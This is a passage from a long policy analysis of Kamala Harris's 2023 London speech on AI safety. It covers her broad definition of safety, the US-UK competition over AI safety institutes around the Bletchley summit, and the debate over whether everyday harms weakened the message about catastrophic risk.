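Shortly before the speech, a White House official sent reporters a written explanation of it, which Bilbassy-Charters circulated in her pool reports. The official wrote that the administration knew many people wanted governments and companies to keep an "overriding focus" on catastrophic threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. The United States agreed these risks were profound, the official wrote, but Harris was using her time in Britain to argue for action on bias, discrimination and disinformation too, and believed that governments "can and must address both categories of harm".

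According to the official, Harris had often asked "existential to whom?" when she spoke about AI. Related questions were whose biases go into the code, who gains from adopting AI quickly, who suffers most when it goes wrong, and who has been included in the discussions. The official said these questions arose because major technological changes had often left out workers, women, communities of colour and people outside the richest countries, so governments should write rules early, before problems "fester".

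These questions are about who is harmed rather than how large the harm is. Extinction would affect everyone, while everyday harms fall unevenly. A face recognition system that rarely makes mistakes may still make most of them about one group of people, and an official who looks only at the overall error rate would miss this.

Other White House officials told Politico that Harris had included this part of the speech on purpose. Politico's reporters called it "a gentle rebuke" to Sunak's summit. The advocacy group Tech Oversight Project later reprinted their article as *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak's AI summit kicks off* (2024). The officials were there to promote the speech, but earlier events support their account.

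In July 2023 Harris invited consumer, labour and civil rights leaders to discuss AI. According to the White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting*, they told the administration about scams aimed at elderly people, a biased algorithm that denied women job interviews, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers monitored them. The guests included the heads of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation; the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group; and Encode Justice, a youth campaign on AI. All three organisations signed public letters about AI safety in the weeks around the summit. Harris therefore already shared her position with an American coalition when she took it to London, so the coalition's praise afterwards is not independent evidence that she was right.

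Democrats in Congress wanted the same thing. On 31 October, Markey and Jacobs (2023) and 21 colleagues wrote to Harris, asking her to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" at the summit. They agreed that reducing global security risks was an important priority, but said existing harms to workers, consumers and marginalised communities were urgent too. They cited decisions about who gets housing, credit, jobs and education, and about how the criminal justice system treats people. A letter sent the day before can hardly have shaped the speech, but it shows that the definition had support at home. In a statement the next day, *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2023), the two praised Harris for adopting the definition.

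For the phrase about an inclusive definition, the members of Congress cited *AI safety on whose terms?*, an article in the journal *Science* by Lazar and Nelson (2023). Lazar and Nelson argued that the technical research programme then known as AI safety could not answer the most important questions by itself. They noted that companies were investing in that programme while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from their current products. They wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which means studying an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. They thought this was the only way to limit both the dangers of advanced AI and those of the present.

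### The measures Harris announced

Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same speech, along with several measures that had much less to do with frontier AI. The most substantial was a set of draft rules for the federal government's own use of AI. In the Federal Register, the Office of Management and Budget, which supervises federal agencies for the president, proposed minimum practices for any use of AI that affected the public's rights or safety (OMB, 2023). According to *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023), agencies would have to assess a system's impact, monitor and reduce its risks, train its operators, consult the public and give people a way to appeal. The rules would apply in health, education, employment, benefits, policing, immigration, transport and critical infrastructure.

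These rules dealt mainly with everyday harms, although a failure in critical infrastructure could be very large. They came closest to helping the people in Harris's examples, but they applied only to federal agencies, so they would not have covered a private insurer that cut off a patient or a city police force that trusted a false match. Nothing in the package gave a direct remedy to the woman whose partner threatened her with deepfakes. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) records that the office took public comments on the draft for about a month and issued a final memorandum on 28 March 2024.

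Harris also said that 30 countries had joined the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States had issued that February. (A later version of the White House fact sheet adds Canada, making 31.) States that endorse the declaration accept that armed forces must use AI in line with international humanitarian law and within a responsible human chain of command. They also accept norms on training, testing and legal review.

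Unlawful or accidental killing by armed forces is a far worse harm than the loss of a health plan, but it does not depend on frontier models, because a simple targeting system can also hit the wrong people. Harris's spectrum could include such killings, but the summit's definition of its subject largely excluded them. The declaration gained support quickly at first, and Vergun (2023), in *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, reported 47 endorsements by mid-November. According to Just Security, the follow-up meetings stopped with the change of US administration in 2025. In February 2026, about a third of the countries at a summit on military AI agreed to a separate declaration, but Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reported that the United States and China did not join.

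The largest sum came from ten private foundations, among them Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Open Society, which committed more than $200 million to AI in the public interest. They planned to organise later grants around protecting democracy and rights, innovation for the public good, workers, transparency and accountability, and international rules. Almost all of this concerns everyday harms, and catastrophic risk does not appear in any of the headings. The pledge also helped fund the kind of organisation that had been criticising the summit.

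Three smaller measures dealt with fraud, disinformation and abuses by governments. The White House planned an online contest to build tools that block robocalls, particularly those that use cloned voices to cheat elderly people. It called on all countries to support standards for marking genuine government content and labelling AI-generated material. It also planned to work with the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of 38 countries, on a pledge to respect human rights when governments buy and use AI.

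None of these six measures was mainly about catastrophic risk from frontier models, but Harris reminded her audience that the executive order Biden had signed two days earlier would require developers to give the government their safety test results. She also called for legislation, which the administration could not pass alone. Without regulation and strong oversight, she said, some technology companies put profit ahead of their customers' wellbeing, the safety of communities and the stability of democracies.

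### Why campaigners and unions agreed

Many campaigners had reached the same conclusion before Harris spoke, and stated it more bluntly. On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Sunak. Cantwell-Corn (2023) announced it on the organisers' behalf in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*. The TUC, a British union federation, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included the AFL-CIO and Amnesty International.

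Critics of the summit called it a closed event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of frontier systems. They wrote that millions of people felt the harms of AI "in the here and now", such as being fired by an algorithm, profiled by postcode when seeking a loan, or policed with discredited crime-prediction software. They said the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected.

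Some of the signatories suspected that the British government had its own reasons for holding a summit about future models, which would not examine how the state was already using AI. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said that British public bodies were already using automated decision-making in ways that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale". Amnesty International UK's *Sunak's AI Summit should consider possible discriminatory impact of the technology* pointed out that Sunak had promoted AI a week earlier as a way to "clamp down" on benefit fraud.

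On 1 November, twelve invited organisations and individuals issued the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which called for binding regulation of "the full range of risks". Their argument was more careful than the open letter's. They wrote that there was a decade of evidence on discrimination, privacy failures and other harms from existing systems, and that governments already knew how to tackle many of these harms and should start by enforcing existing laws. They argued that this would also help with later dangers, because a society needs institutions and legal powers that can deal with current problems if it is to be prepared for new ones.

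That last argument is the most likely to persuade people who worry mainly about catastrophe. One of the signatories was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. The twelve demanded independent testing, legal liability and regulators who can impose penalties, all of which would be useful against models that help make weapons as well as models that discriminate. The argument is weaker for loss of control. Enforcing housing law well doesn't teach an agency how to tell whether a model is deceiving its developers, which would take separate research.

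### The fear that distant risks serve large companies

Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of the technology industry, made the argument about companies directly to the leaders and executives. She was one of three civil society representatives at the table on 2 November, according to Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing*. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak*, Kak (2023) warned that a few companies were increasing their already dominant hold over the economy and social institutions. Speakers at the summit had talked as if ever larger models were inevitable, she said, but these need chips, cloud computing and data that only a few firms control.

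Her remarks and those of the other critics suggest three ways in which attention to distant risks could benefit these firms. First, if the danger lies in future models, the products already on sale escape scrutiny. Kak asked what would happen to systems "publicly available today with known impacts" on jobs, privacy and information. Second, if only the builders of frontier models understand the danger, governments will depend on them for advice. The twelve signatories of the communique, including Kak's institute, objected to treating "a narrow section of the AI industry as the primary experts". Third, the companies can offer voluntary promises in place of law. Kak welcomed the agreement on testing models before release but called it "fragile", because nobody could expect a company to correct its products against its own business interests unless it was forced to.

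Before her main remarks, Kak responded to the testing agreement by asking "safety for whom?", much as Vice President Harris had asked "existential to whom?". Kak also cited Harris's examples of the patient and the prisoner. Harris had asked whether those harms were existential, and Kak said they were.

Hall and Ray were less hostile to the industry. In *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, they wrote that discussion of AI had shifted sharply towards existential and catastrophic risk since the release of ChatGPT, partly because American technology companies were sending their executives into policy debates and shaping the agenda. They thought the companies' involvement was useful, because rules were unlikely to work without their support, but that it also made it harder to deal with misinformation, copyright infringement and threats to elections. They suggested that the next summits,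 in South Korea and France, should set aside time to question the companies about harms to communities today.

The fear is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the distant risks are unreal, because a company may gain from a warning that is true. The American example also suggests that talk of catastrophe doesn't always spare the largest firms. The most concrete legal duty in the executive order, reporting on very large models, fell on those firms in particular.

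People who hold this view also argue that frightening stories about the future make people care less about the present. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential threats from AI, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. All then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

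The existential headlines made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants in every group thought more likely. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a hint that the headlines had distracted them from those harms. But the result narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

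This is good evidence against the popular form of the worry. It is less relevant to the unions' and campaigners' fear that ministers would give their time, money and invitations to one set of risks at the expense of another. A two-day summit has limited time to discuss both, even if members of the public can worry about both.

### The reply that everyday harms had other forums

British officials replied that they had kept the summit narrow because other forums already dealt with bias and misinformation. In its introduction to the event, the UK government denied that it was trying "to minimise the wider societal risks" of AI and wrote that the summit should complement existing work. Misuse and loss of control of frontier models had no comparable forum. If every meeting about AI had to cover every harm, the newest and least understood ones might never be discussed properly.

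This is a strong answer to the charge that the agenda was too narrow, but the claim about forums needs some qualification because the G7 had published a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI two days before the summit, although China is not a G7 member. The critics had a better reply about the other half of the division of labour. They wanted enforceable law, and most of the international work the British pointed to had produced principles and voluntary measures.

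The reply also does not refute Harris's definition, since British officials had defined AI safety almost as broadly. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, told a committee of MPs that bias and discrimination were "dimensions of safety", along with electoral interference and misinformation, according to the UK Parliament transcript. At Bletchley he told reporters that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown". Companies were already training models in some cases 50 times more powerful than current ones, he said, so the dangers of frontier AI were near-term as well.

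The delegates also discussed everyday harms. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the roundtable summary for the session on AI in society described the risks of known frontier systems as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". This is very close to how Harris used "existential", probably in part because the session's chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, also signed the civil society communique. Participants in the session on loss of control used "existential" in its strict sense, concluding that current models posed no such risk but that nobody could rule it out for future ones.

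The two governments therefore agreed more about what safety meant than the headlines about a rebuke suggested. They disagreed about whether a summit with "AI Safety" in its name could focus on one part of the subject without leading people to think that AI safety covered nothing else.

### Whether "safety" was the right word

Later publication trends give some support to the worry about the name. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5 per cent of the papers to 6.4 per cent and overtook research on AI ethics. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Part of that gap follows from the method, because the researchers told the models to choose one category for each paper and to put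 discrimination and privacy under ethics, and misuse and loss of control under safety.

Silva and Oduro also surveyed company policy. Most of the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and require safeguards when a model crosses them, but most have no threshold for discrimination, however widespread. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. The chipmaker NVIDIA covers unlawful discrimination "at scale", and the Canadian developer Cohere covers harm from ordinary use. By 2026, the companies had mostly adopted the narrower meaning of safety that Harris had argued against.

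Nineteen advocacy groups and unions thanked Harris for "shifting public attention" to immediate harms in a letter that the Tech Oversight Project (2023) published on 10 November. But some critics doubted that a broader definition of AI safety would help much. On 15 November, Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, advised people who cared about those harms to resist the safety label altogether. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) called Harris's definition smart politics because it gave two rival camps a common slogan. But he feared that it would reduce political disputes about surveillance and workers' declining power to technical ones about audits and reporting.

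His precedent was the Truman administration's promise of a "right to safety" for Black Americans threatened by white mobs. Drawing on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, he argued that reformers who set out to end violence had instead modernised the police and helped to fill American prisons. The analogy is loose, but the draft rules for federal agencies do resemble what he was warning about. They would have required an agency to assess, monitor and explain an AI system that decides who receives benefits, and to let people appeal against its decisions. The agency would still mostly have been free to choose whether to use such a system.

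## The view that the United States was competing with Britain for leadership

The Biden administration may have wanted to write the rules for AI itself, whatever it thought of the dangers. Sunak hoped the summit would make Britain the place where countries dealt with AI safety, and on this view the administration did not intend to leave that role to him. Between 30 October and 1 November 2023, Biden signed his executive order, Raimondo announced an institute much like the one Sunak had just promised, and Harris gave her main speech in London instead of at Bletchley.

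### What American officials claimed

The best evidence of rivalry is that American officials openly said they wanted to lead. Just before Biden signed the order, Harris said that "when it comes to AI, America is a global leader", and that no other country could build a global consensus in the same way. The founder of Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, quoted her in the Financial Times and praised her honesty, though not her diplomacy.

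On the eve of the summit, a White House official said that Harris was going to Britain to "reassert US global leadership on AI" and to "rally the world to join us" (Stickings, *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks*, 2023). The background notes that Bilbassy-Charters circulated the next day said that the United States "will continue to lead" and that its domestic measures were a model for the world. The White House fact sheet on Harris's announcements also presented them as proof of American leadership. Global Government Forum's *Governments set out plan to ensure AI safety* (2023) lists advancing American leadership worldwide among the executive order's intended results.

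In the speech itself, Harris was more restrained. She said the administration intended its domestic AI policies to "serve as a model for global policy". She had just discussed rules for the federal government's own use of AI, and she may have meant only those. Stickings (2023) understood her that way in *Kamala Harris launches US push to shape AI 'in the public interest'*. Her reason was that AI developed in one country can affect billions of people elsewhere, which is a good argument for common rules but doesn't show that the rules should be American.

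Harris's omissions are more suggestive. She mentioned Sunak's summit once, near the start. Her list of partners for continued US work on AI safety included the G7 and the United Nations but not the new series of summits. She announced the American institute without mentioning the British one.

### Timing and place

Sunak had promised the "world's first" AI safety institute on 26 October, and the Americans announced theirs six days later. Stickings called this an imitation. Nigel Toon, who ran the British chip company Graphcore and attended the summit, said, "Just as we announced our AI safety institute, the Americans announced theirs". Coulter and Sandle (2023) reported his remark for Reuters in *AI summit a start but global agreement a distant hope*, along with a suggestion from unnamed people that Harris had upstaged Sunak.

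Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the US "definitely cut across the summit". He called the timing "insensitive" because Sunak was trying to show the world that Britain was in the lead. GZERO Media (2023) wrote that Biden's order had drawn some attention away from Sunak. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government in London, judged the summit a success but wrote that America's "assertive positioning" beforehand could have made Britain look lightweight. He thought other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" British hopes of global leadership.

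None of these observers offered inside evidence of American motives. They inferred them largely from timing, which is weak support because Biden may just have wanted a policy in place before the summit. Raimondo said in her prepared remarks that the institute would carry out priorities of the executive order, so her department seems unlikely to have invented it in the six days after Sunak's speech. However, American officials may have known about his plans before he announced them.

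The choice of the embassy looks more deliberate. According to Bloomberg, Harris spoke away from the conference to allow for more press attention, and her team was pleased with how much she got. Few people would have heard a speech in the closed leaders' sessions, but the opening session on 1 November was livestreamed, and Raimondo spoke there. Whatever its purpose, a vice-presidential speech in London that afternoon was bound to compete with the summit for coverage.

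### The British hope for a testing hub

Britain stood to lose influence if other countries relied less on its new AI safety institute. The UK government launched the institute on 2 November, calling it "a new global hub" for testing AI and saying that international support put Britain "in prime position to become the home of AI safety". Donelan said it would be "an international standard bearer". Neither the government nor Donelan said in these statements that other countries should leave testing to London.

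Axios thought the summit had settled the question of leadership in Britain's favour, and reported that countries had come together to test models at the London institute. The safety-testing statement doesn't support this, since it left the oversight of American models to the United States. Sunak himself said in a UK government press release (2023) that the institute would play "a vital role in leading this work". Tech Monitor doubted that it could become the global standard bearer now that the United States had an institute too. Among the governments that sent messages of support, Japan praised British leadership, while Germany said it was "interestedly taking notice".

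Britain had a head start. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 and persuaded them to let a British task force test their models before release. Nobody had worked out what that access would involve. British officials asked for the models' weights, which would have allowed much deeper inspection than typing questions into a chatbot. The companies refused to hand over the weights, their most valuable property. The officials found they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, dropped the request and privately conceded it had been a mistake.

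They also worried that company staff might watch the tests and then adjust a model to pass them. The companies agreed not to keep logs of what the testers did, which was useful, but Britain had obtained this by persuasion. All three companies were American or American-owned, and the US government, unlike Britain's, could legally require reports on their largest models. Another institute in the companies' home country therefore threatened the London hub, even if nobody in Washington intended it to.

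### What the two governments replied

Both governments denied any tension. Their most specific account of the timing came from unnamed officials. On 8 November, however, two named participants answered questions from members of Parliament: Clifford, who had helped prepare the summit for Sunak, and Emran Mian, a senior official in Donelan's department. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records their answers.

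| Claim | Who made it | Named? |
|---|---|---|
| Washington told London about its institute months earlier, and the announcement's overlap with the summit was deliberate | A British official, to Bloomberg | No |
| The administration worked very closely with Britain on the summit and on its own policy announcements | An American official, to Bloomberg | No |
| The United States "confirmed shortly before the summit" that it would create an institute | Mian, to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Yes |
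| The British had "good conversations" with American officials before Biden signed the order | Mian, to the same committee | Yes |
| The British were in close contact with the White House and the Commerce Department, weekly and then daily | Clifford, to the same committee | Yes |
| The American institute was "a very welcome development" | Sunak, at his closing press conference | Yes |
| The two institutes would work "in lockstep" | Raimondo, in a UK government press release | Yes |

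The named witnesses' accounts show that the two governments talked constantly and that London knew about the institute before the summit, but not that London agreed to the date. Mian's "shortly before" is consistent with the unnamed official's "months" if the Americans raised the idea in the summer and settled it in October, but it is also consistent with a late warning that left Britain little choice. Mian did not sound as if he was describing a finished joint plan. He spoke of the institution that the Americans "may create" a week after Harris had said that she and Biden had established it.

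Sunak's welcome for the new US institute tells us little about how he felt, because a host who needed American cooperation could hardly have complained in public. On the day of the announcement, he praised the institute when he met Harris, according to the UK government's *PM meeting with US Vice President Kamala Harris* (2023), and in front of reporters he called her speech "incredibly significant". Clifford told the committee that Raimondo had given British leadership a "full-throated endorsement". In her prepared text, however, she thanked the hosts, welcomed their institute and promised a formal partnership, but did not mention British leadership.

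The British were competing as well. Greg Clark, who chaired the committee, recalled that Donelan had responded to the American plans by saying Britain could do it "a lot quicker" because it already had an organisation in place. Clark was not convinced that Britain was ahead. He pointed out that the White House's draft rules called for a chief AI officer in each federal agency, while Britain's voluntary standard for disclosing how public bodies use algorithms had produced only six reports in more than a year. Mian replied that "on safety, we are moving very quickly".

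He and Clark were talking about different things. Britain led in testing frontier models, while the United States led in writing rules for AI already in use. Sunak's AI minister planned no bill for the coming session of Parliament, so Washington could claim leadership in rule-making without taking much from Britain. The two countries clashed over testing, where Britain most hoped to lead.

Government papers could settle how far the two sides agreed on the timing. The most useful would be messages between Downing Street or Donelan's department and the White House or Commerce Department from June to October 2023, along with the American decision papers on the institute. If a British note written before Sunak's speech on 26 October mentions both the American institute and a plan to announce it at Bletchley, the charge of upstaging largely fails on that point. If the first mention comes after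 the speech, the unnamed British official was probably saving face. Papers about the institute would not explain why Biden signed the order on 30 October or why Harris spoke where she did. The evidence on those decisions would be the White House's scheduling records and anything that shows when London learned of the plans.

### Other rivals, and whether rivalry excludes concern

Britain may not have been Washington's main rival. Coulter and Sandle reported that, according to attendees, the United States, the European Union and China had each tried to assert their dominance at the summit. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, said she had come "to sell our AI Act". Bruno Le Maire, the French economy minister, warned that it would be "a failure for all of us" if one country had all the technology and all the companies.

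In June, Sunak had described the United States and Britain as "the world's foremost democratic AI powers", according to ITPro Today. But British AI companies attracted $4.4 billion of investment in 2022, less than a tenth of the American total, according to figures from Stanford University's AI Index cited by Bloomberg. An American official who talked about reasserting global leadership could easily have been thinking of the European Union and China. If so, Sunak's summit suffered from a contest in which Britain was a minor competitor.

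Later events also count against the idea that Washington was determined to take over testing. When the two governments signed their partnership in April 2024, the United States had committed $10 million to its institute and Britain had committed £100 million to its own. Donelan told TIME that the Americans could "lean on us a little bit" while they set theirs up. She rejected the suggestion that they were not doing their share, arguing that they could also draw on expertise elsewhere in government. Even so, if Washington had badly wanted Britain's role, it would probably have spent more.

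By January 2025, the British institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch, and had carried out joint evaluations with its American partner. TIME nevertheless suggested that the American institute might be better placed to lead, because it could secure access to the most powerful models without Britain if necessary. The American institute had signed its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The United States still had the advantage of being home to the companies, although Trump's election had made its institute's future uncertain.

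A government can want to lead and also take the risk seriously. If it fears what a new model could do, it has good reason to want its own people to test it, particularly when a domestic company developed it. Morten Løkkegaard, a Danish member of the European Parliament, told Axios (2023) that "of course" leaders wanted to show their voters they were on top of AI, and that this was "very positive" and overdue. Tegmark, who attended the summit, called the governments' series of safety announcements a "race to the top".

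Tegmark's optimism was premature, because governments had yet to do most of the testing they had promised. But rivalry would be evidence against American concern about safety only if Washington had given up some safety for status, for example by keeping test results from the British or discouraging American companies from working with them. There is no sign of either in this period. Under the 2024 agreement, the two institutes were to use the same testing methods, exchange staff and share information about the dangers they found.

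## Did Harris's definition of safety add to the catastrophic-risk message or weaken it?

On 1 November, two members of the same administration described the dangers of AI very differently. Raimondo spoke to the delegates at Bletchley about the most advanced models, while Harris told her guests in London that safety covered everything from threats to humanity to a person losing their health plan. Harris did mention catastrophic risk, but people disagree about whether discussing it alongside harms to individuals strengthened or weakened that message.

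One view is that Harris's wider definition of safety kept catastrophic risk and added other harms to it. She spoke of "threats to humanity as a whole, as well as" threats to people and institutions, so anyone who accepted her definition had to include threats to humanity. *What Kamala Harris means for AI regulation*, a July 2024 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, took this view. It presented her as someone who took existential risks seriously, wanted laws against them, and was "also" interested in broadening the term to cover present-day harms.

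The other side holds that calling the loss of a health plan "existential" makes the word meaningless. Once it covers any grave misfortune, officials have no short way to refer to the end of humanity, and that rarer and larger danger competes for attention and money with harms that are easier to picture.

### The critics' case

Zvi Mowshowitz, who regards human extinction as a serious possibility, made the complaint most sharply. He was responding to Harris's remarks on 29 November at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times business conference, where she said that existential risks from AI "are real" but that one should also ask "existential to whom?" She mentioned the Terminator films and said many people would argue that a conflict between machines and humans should be taken seriously as a possibility. "It is not a current threat", she added. She then described an elderly person who gives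 away their life savings because a cloned voice sounds like a grandson in trouble.

Mowshowitz, in *AI #41* (2023), replied that Harris knew perfectly well who the "whom" was. He wrote that "existential" has nothing to do with how anyone feels: "It means death." His point about language is hard to dispute, because asking who suffers makes sense when a harm affects only some people, and extinction would affect everyone.

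In *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a post on Biden's order, Mowshowitz had already given a practical reason for keeping the two apart. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, and Jim Fan of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted governments to regulate applications of AI, such as medical tools and self-driving cars, but not the underlying models. Mowshowitz answered that a sufficiently capable model is dangerous whatever its makers intend it for. He argued that if a company releases such a model for anyone to download and modify, people will eventually use it for everything it can do, and forbidding some uses won't help.

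Most of Harris's examples suit Ng's approach. A regulator can tell an insurer how to use an algorithm, or forbid police to arrest someone based on a face match alone, without knowing much about the system's training. By Mowshowitz's argument, the same regulator would be helpless against a model that nobody could control. An official who calls both problems "safety" may assume that one kind of remedy will work for both.

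Fan offered a counterexample that happens to support Harris's definition of safety. Someone could mount a gun on a robot dog and add an image-recognition program trained to pick out people by ethnicity. The program would need fewer than 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and a tiny fraction of the computing power used for a large language model. Harris's definition covers this weapon, but rules aimed only at frontier models would not.

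Mowshowitz was also much kinder to the administration's policy than to its vice president. He pointed out that the executive order's section on future frontier models rightly targeted the models themselves, while later sections dealt with particular applications and harms. He described the reaction to the order among people worried about catastrophe as "cautious optimism". Even in the post attacking Harris, he wrote that people who wanted reasonable AI policy would have to hope she won the next election, because Trump had already said he would revoke the order.

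Harris may also have used "existential" broadly out of habit. According to the official transcript, *Remarks by the Vice President in a Moderated Conversation* (2023), in the same DealBook interview she called climate change "an existential crisis" and described the question of whether NATO still had a reason to exist as "an existential question". She clearly wasn't belittling either. This habit supports the complaint that she used the word too loosely, but it weakens the inference that she did so because she took extinction lightly.

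At least one hostile review criticised the substance of the London speech rather than the word. The Spectator Australia's *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023) dismissed the speech as "14 minutes of waffle", a complaint that someone with no particular fear of catastrophe could share.

### Frank's reading

Michael Frank, at CSIS, interpreted the speech that alarmed Mowshowitz differently. Frank thought the summit's greatest point of contention was whether a focus on frontier models "actively undermines" work on bias, discrimination and dehumanised automation. He wrote that Harris "channeled" that criticism, arguably in a more diplomatic form. He was describing a distraction from present harms towards distant ones, the reverse of the one that worried Mowshowitz.

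Frank's word "diplomatic" is important because Harris did not repeat the charge of the summit's blunter critics, who thought powerful companies had taken over the idea of AI safety, against the British agenda. She called present harms "additional threats" that "also" demanded action. If she was passing on the sceptics' criticism, she left out the part that conflicted with concern about catastrophe.

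Frank also gave a reason to think that Harris's approach might help. He noted that humans might never lose control of AI, but that AI was certain to spread through the economy, bringing risks of discrimination and job losses. He thought policymakers were underestimating how sceptical, and in some cases angry, workers, artists and civil rights groups had become. A government that wants support for rules on frontier models may need these people, and is unlikely to win them over by telling them that their complaints are a separate issue. This political argument is plausible, but Frank offered no evidence that the speech changed any sceptic's mind about catastrophic risk.

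He quoted only the speech's line about the health plan. A reader who knew the speech only from his article would not learn that Harris had mentioned biological weapons. This somewhat supports the critics, since a careful analyst with no quarrel with her reported only half of her message.

### Four texts compared

Readers can check the American position at the summit against four documents: Harris's speech, Raimondo's prepared speech, the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2023) on Harris's announcements, and the Declaration the United States joined.

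The table counts a sentence as naming catastrophic harm only if it mentions AI harm on a very large scale, such as weapons that could endanger millions or threats to humanity. A sentence names everyday harm if it mentions, by example or as a group, the harms of AI in ordinary use: discrimination, fraud, deception, loss of privacy, or wrong and unsafe decisions about people. A sentence that mentions both counts in both columns. Headings do not count, nor do sentences that only refer back to "these threats" or promise something good, such as privacy, without naming a harm. The last two columns record whether a text describes the danger, even without using the term.

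| Text | Sentences naming catastrophic harm | Sentences naming everyday harm | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, London speech | 2 | 9 | Yes | No |
| Raimondo, prepared speech | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| White House fact sheet | 0 | 6 | Yes, as fraud and deceptive media | No |
| Bletchley Declaration (UK government) | 1 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

By this count, Harris named catastrophic harm more often than Raimondo did. Raimondo spoke of "unique dangers" and "dangerous AI technologies" and compared AI to nuclear weapons, but she never said how many people AI might hurt. Harris did, in her sentence on cyberattacks and biological weapons, so it is hard to argue that Harris kept catastrophic risk out of the American message.

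Harris gave catastrophic risk much less room than everyday harm. Her only two sentences on catastrophe came early in the speech, the second in her definition of safety. She spent the long remainder on American policy, where she mentioned discrimination, privacy and unsafe AI in hospitals but did not mention weapons or humanity as a whole again.

The counts depend on the rule used. If it also covers any danger from the most advanced models, however small, Harris has three qualifying sentences and Raimondo has four, in a speech less than half as long. The fact sheet has one and the Declaration eight. A generous reader could also add two sentences to the fact sheet's total for everyday harm, for its references to "sensitive uses" of AI and to uses that affect the public's rights and safety.

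Harris left out loss of control, which Raimondo and the Declaration both included. This is the most serious gap in Harris's "full spectrum", because loss of control is the danger that most worries critics such as Mowshowitz. Together, the two American speeches covered roughly what the Declaration says about frontier risk. Harris described the scale of the harm, and Raimondo added loss of control as the second way it might come about.

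### What Harris said on 2 November

The next day Harris joined the other leaders at Bletchley. Before her first session had finished, a White House official told reporters what she would say, and Green circulated the account in the pool reports. Harris would tell the leaders to manage the full spectrum of risks, "threats to individuals, communities, institutions, and democracy", without the earlier phrase "humanity as a whole".

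The official said she would then describe American steps in three areas and call on the other leaders to act in each. The steps were standards and tools for telling genuine government content from AI-generated material, an effort to stop lenders, landlords and medical professionals from using discriminatory algorithms, and the new US AI Safety Institute. Only the institute had a clear connection to frontier models. In her second session, with executives and civil society, she would tell companies to put customers, communities and democracy ahead of profit, and say that no conversation about AI's future should sideline workers, rights advocates or affected communities.

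The advance summary of Harris's remarks to leaders who had come to discuss frontier AI is the best evidence that her definition weakened the message, because it did not mention catastrophe. But the summary came from an unnamed official before she spoke, and a similar note the day before had said that governments should address both categories of harm. The omission may reflect a change of emphasis or just a shorter note. The session was closed to the press, so reporters could not hear whether she mentioned catastrophe herself.

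Harris's own account that afternoon supports the same conclusion. In *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters in Bletchley* (2023), she said that part of the American role had been "to require" some understanding and appreciation of the full spectrum of risks. "Require" is a strong word for a guest to use about her host's meeting, and it suggests she believed the other participants would otherwise have concentrated on too few dangers.

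She also restated her view of existential threats, saying that people should define them "not only by what they may be but who they may harm", so the definition might vary with the people involved. This goes further than her London speech, where she said that present harms "feel" existential to many people. If the definition varies from person to person, there is no longer a separate category for human extinction. Mowshowitz's complaint applies most strongly here, although he made it about later remarks.

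When a reporter asked whether the leaders now understood the importance of the full spectrum of risks, Harris replied that the American voice had been "significant", then said she had sought "an equal voice at the table" for civil society. She gave no example of a leader who had changed position. Civil society was still far from having an equal voice. Frank noted that most of the groups in town for the summit had not been invited and met at the British Library instead.

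Another reporter asked about disinformation and the coming elections in Britain and the United States. Harris called disinformation one of the greatest threats to democracy and recalled serving on the Senate Intelligence Committee when it investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. She said most leaders shared the worry. In the whole exchange, about half of which concerned Gaza and Ukraine, nobody asked her about biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and she did not mention them.

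### What people heard

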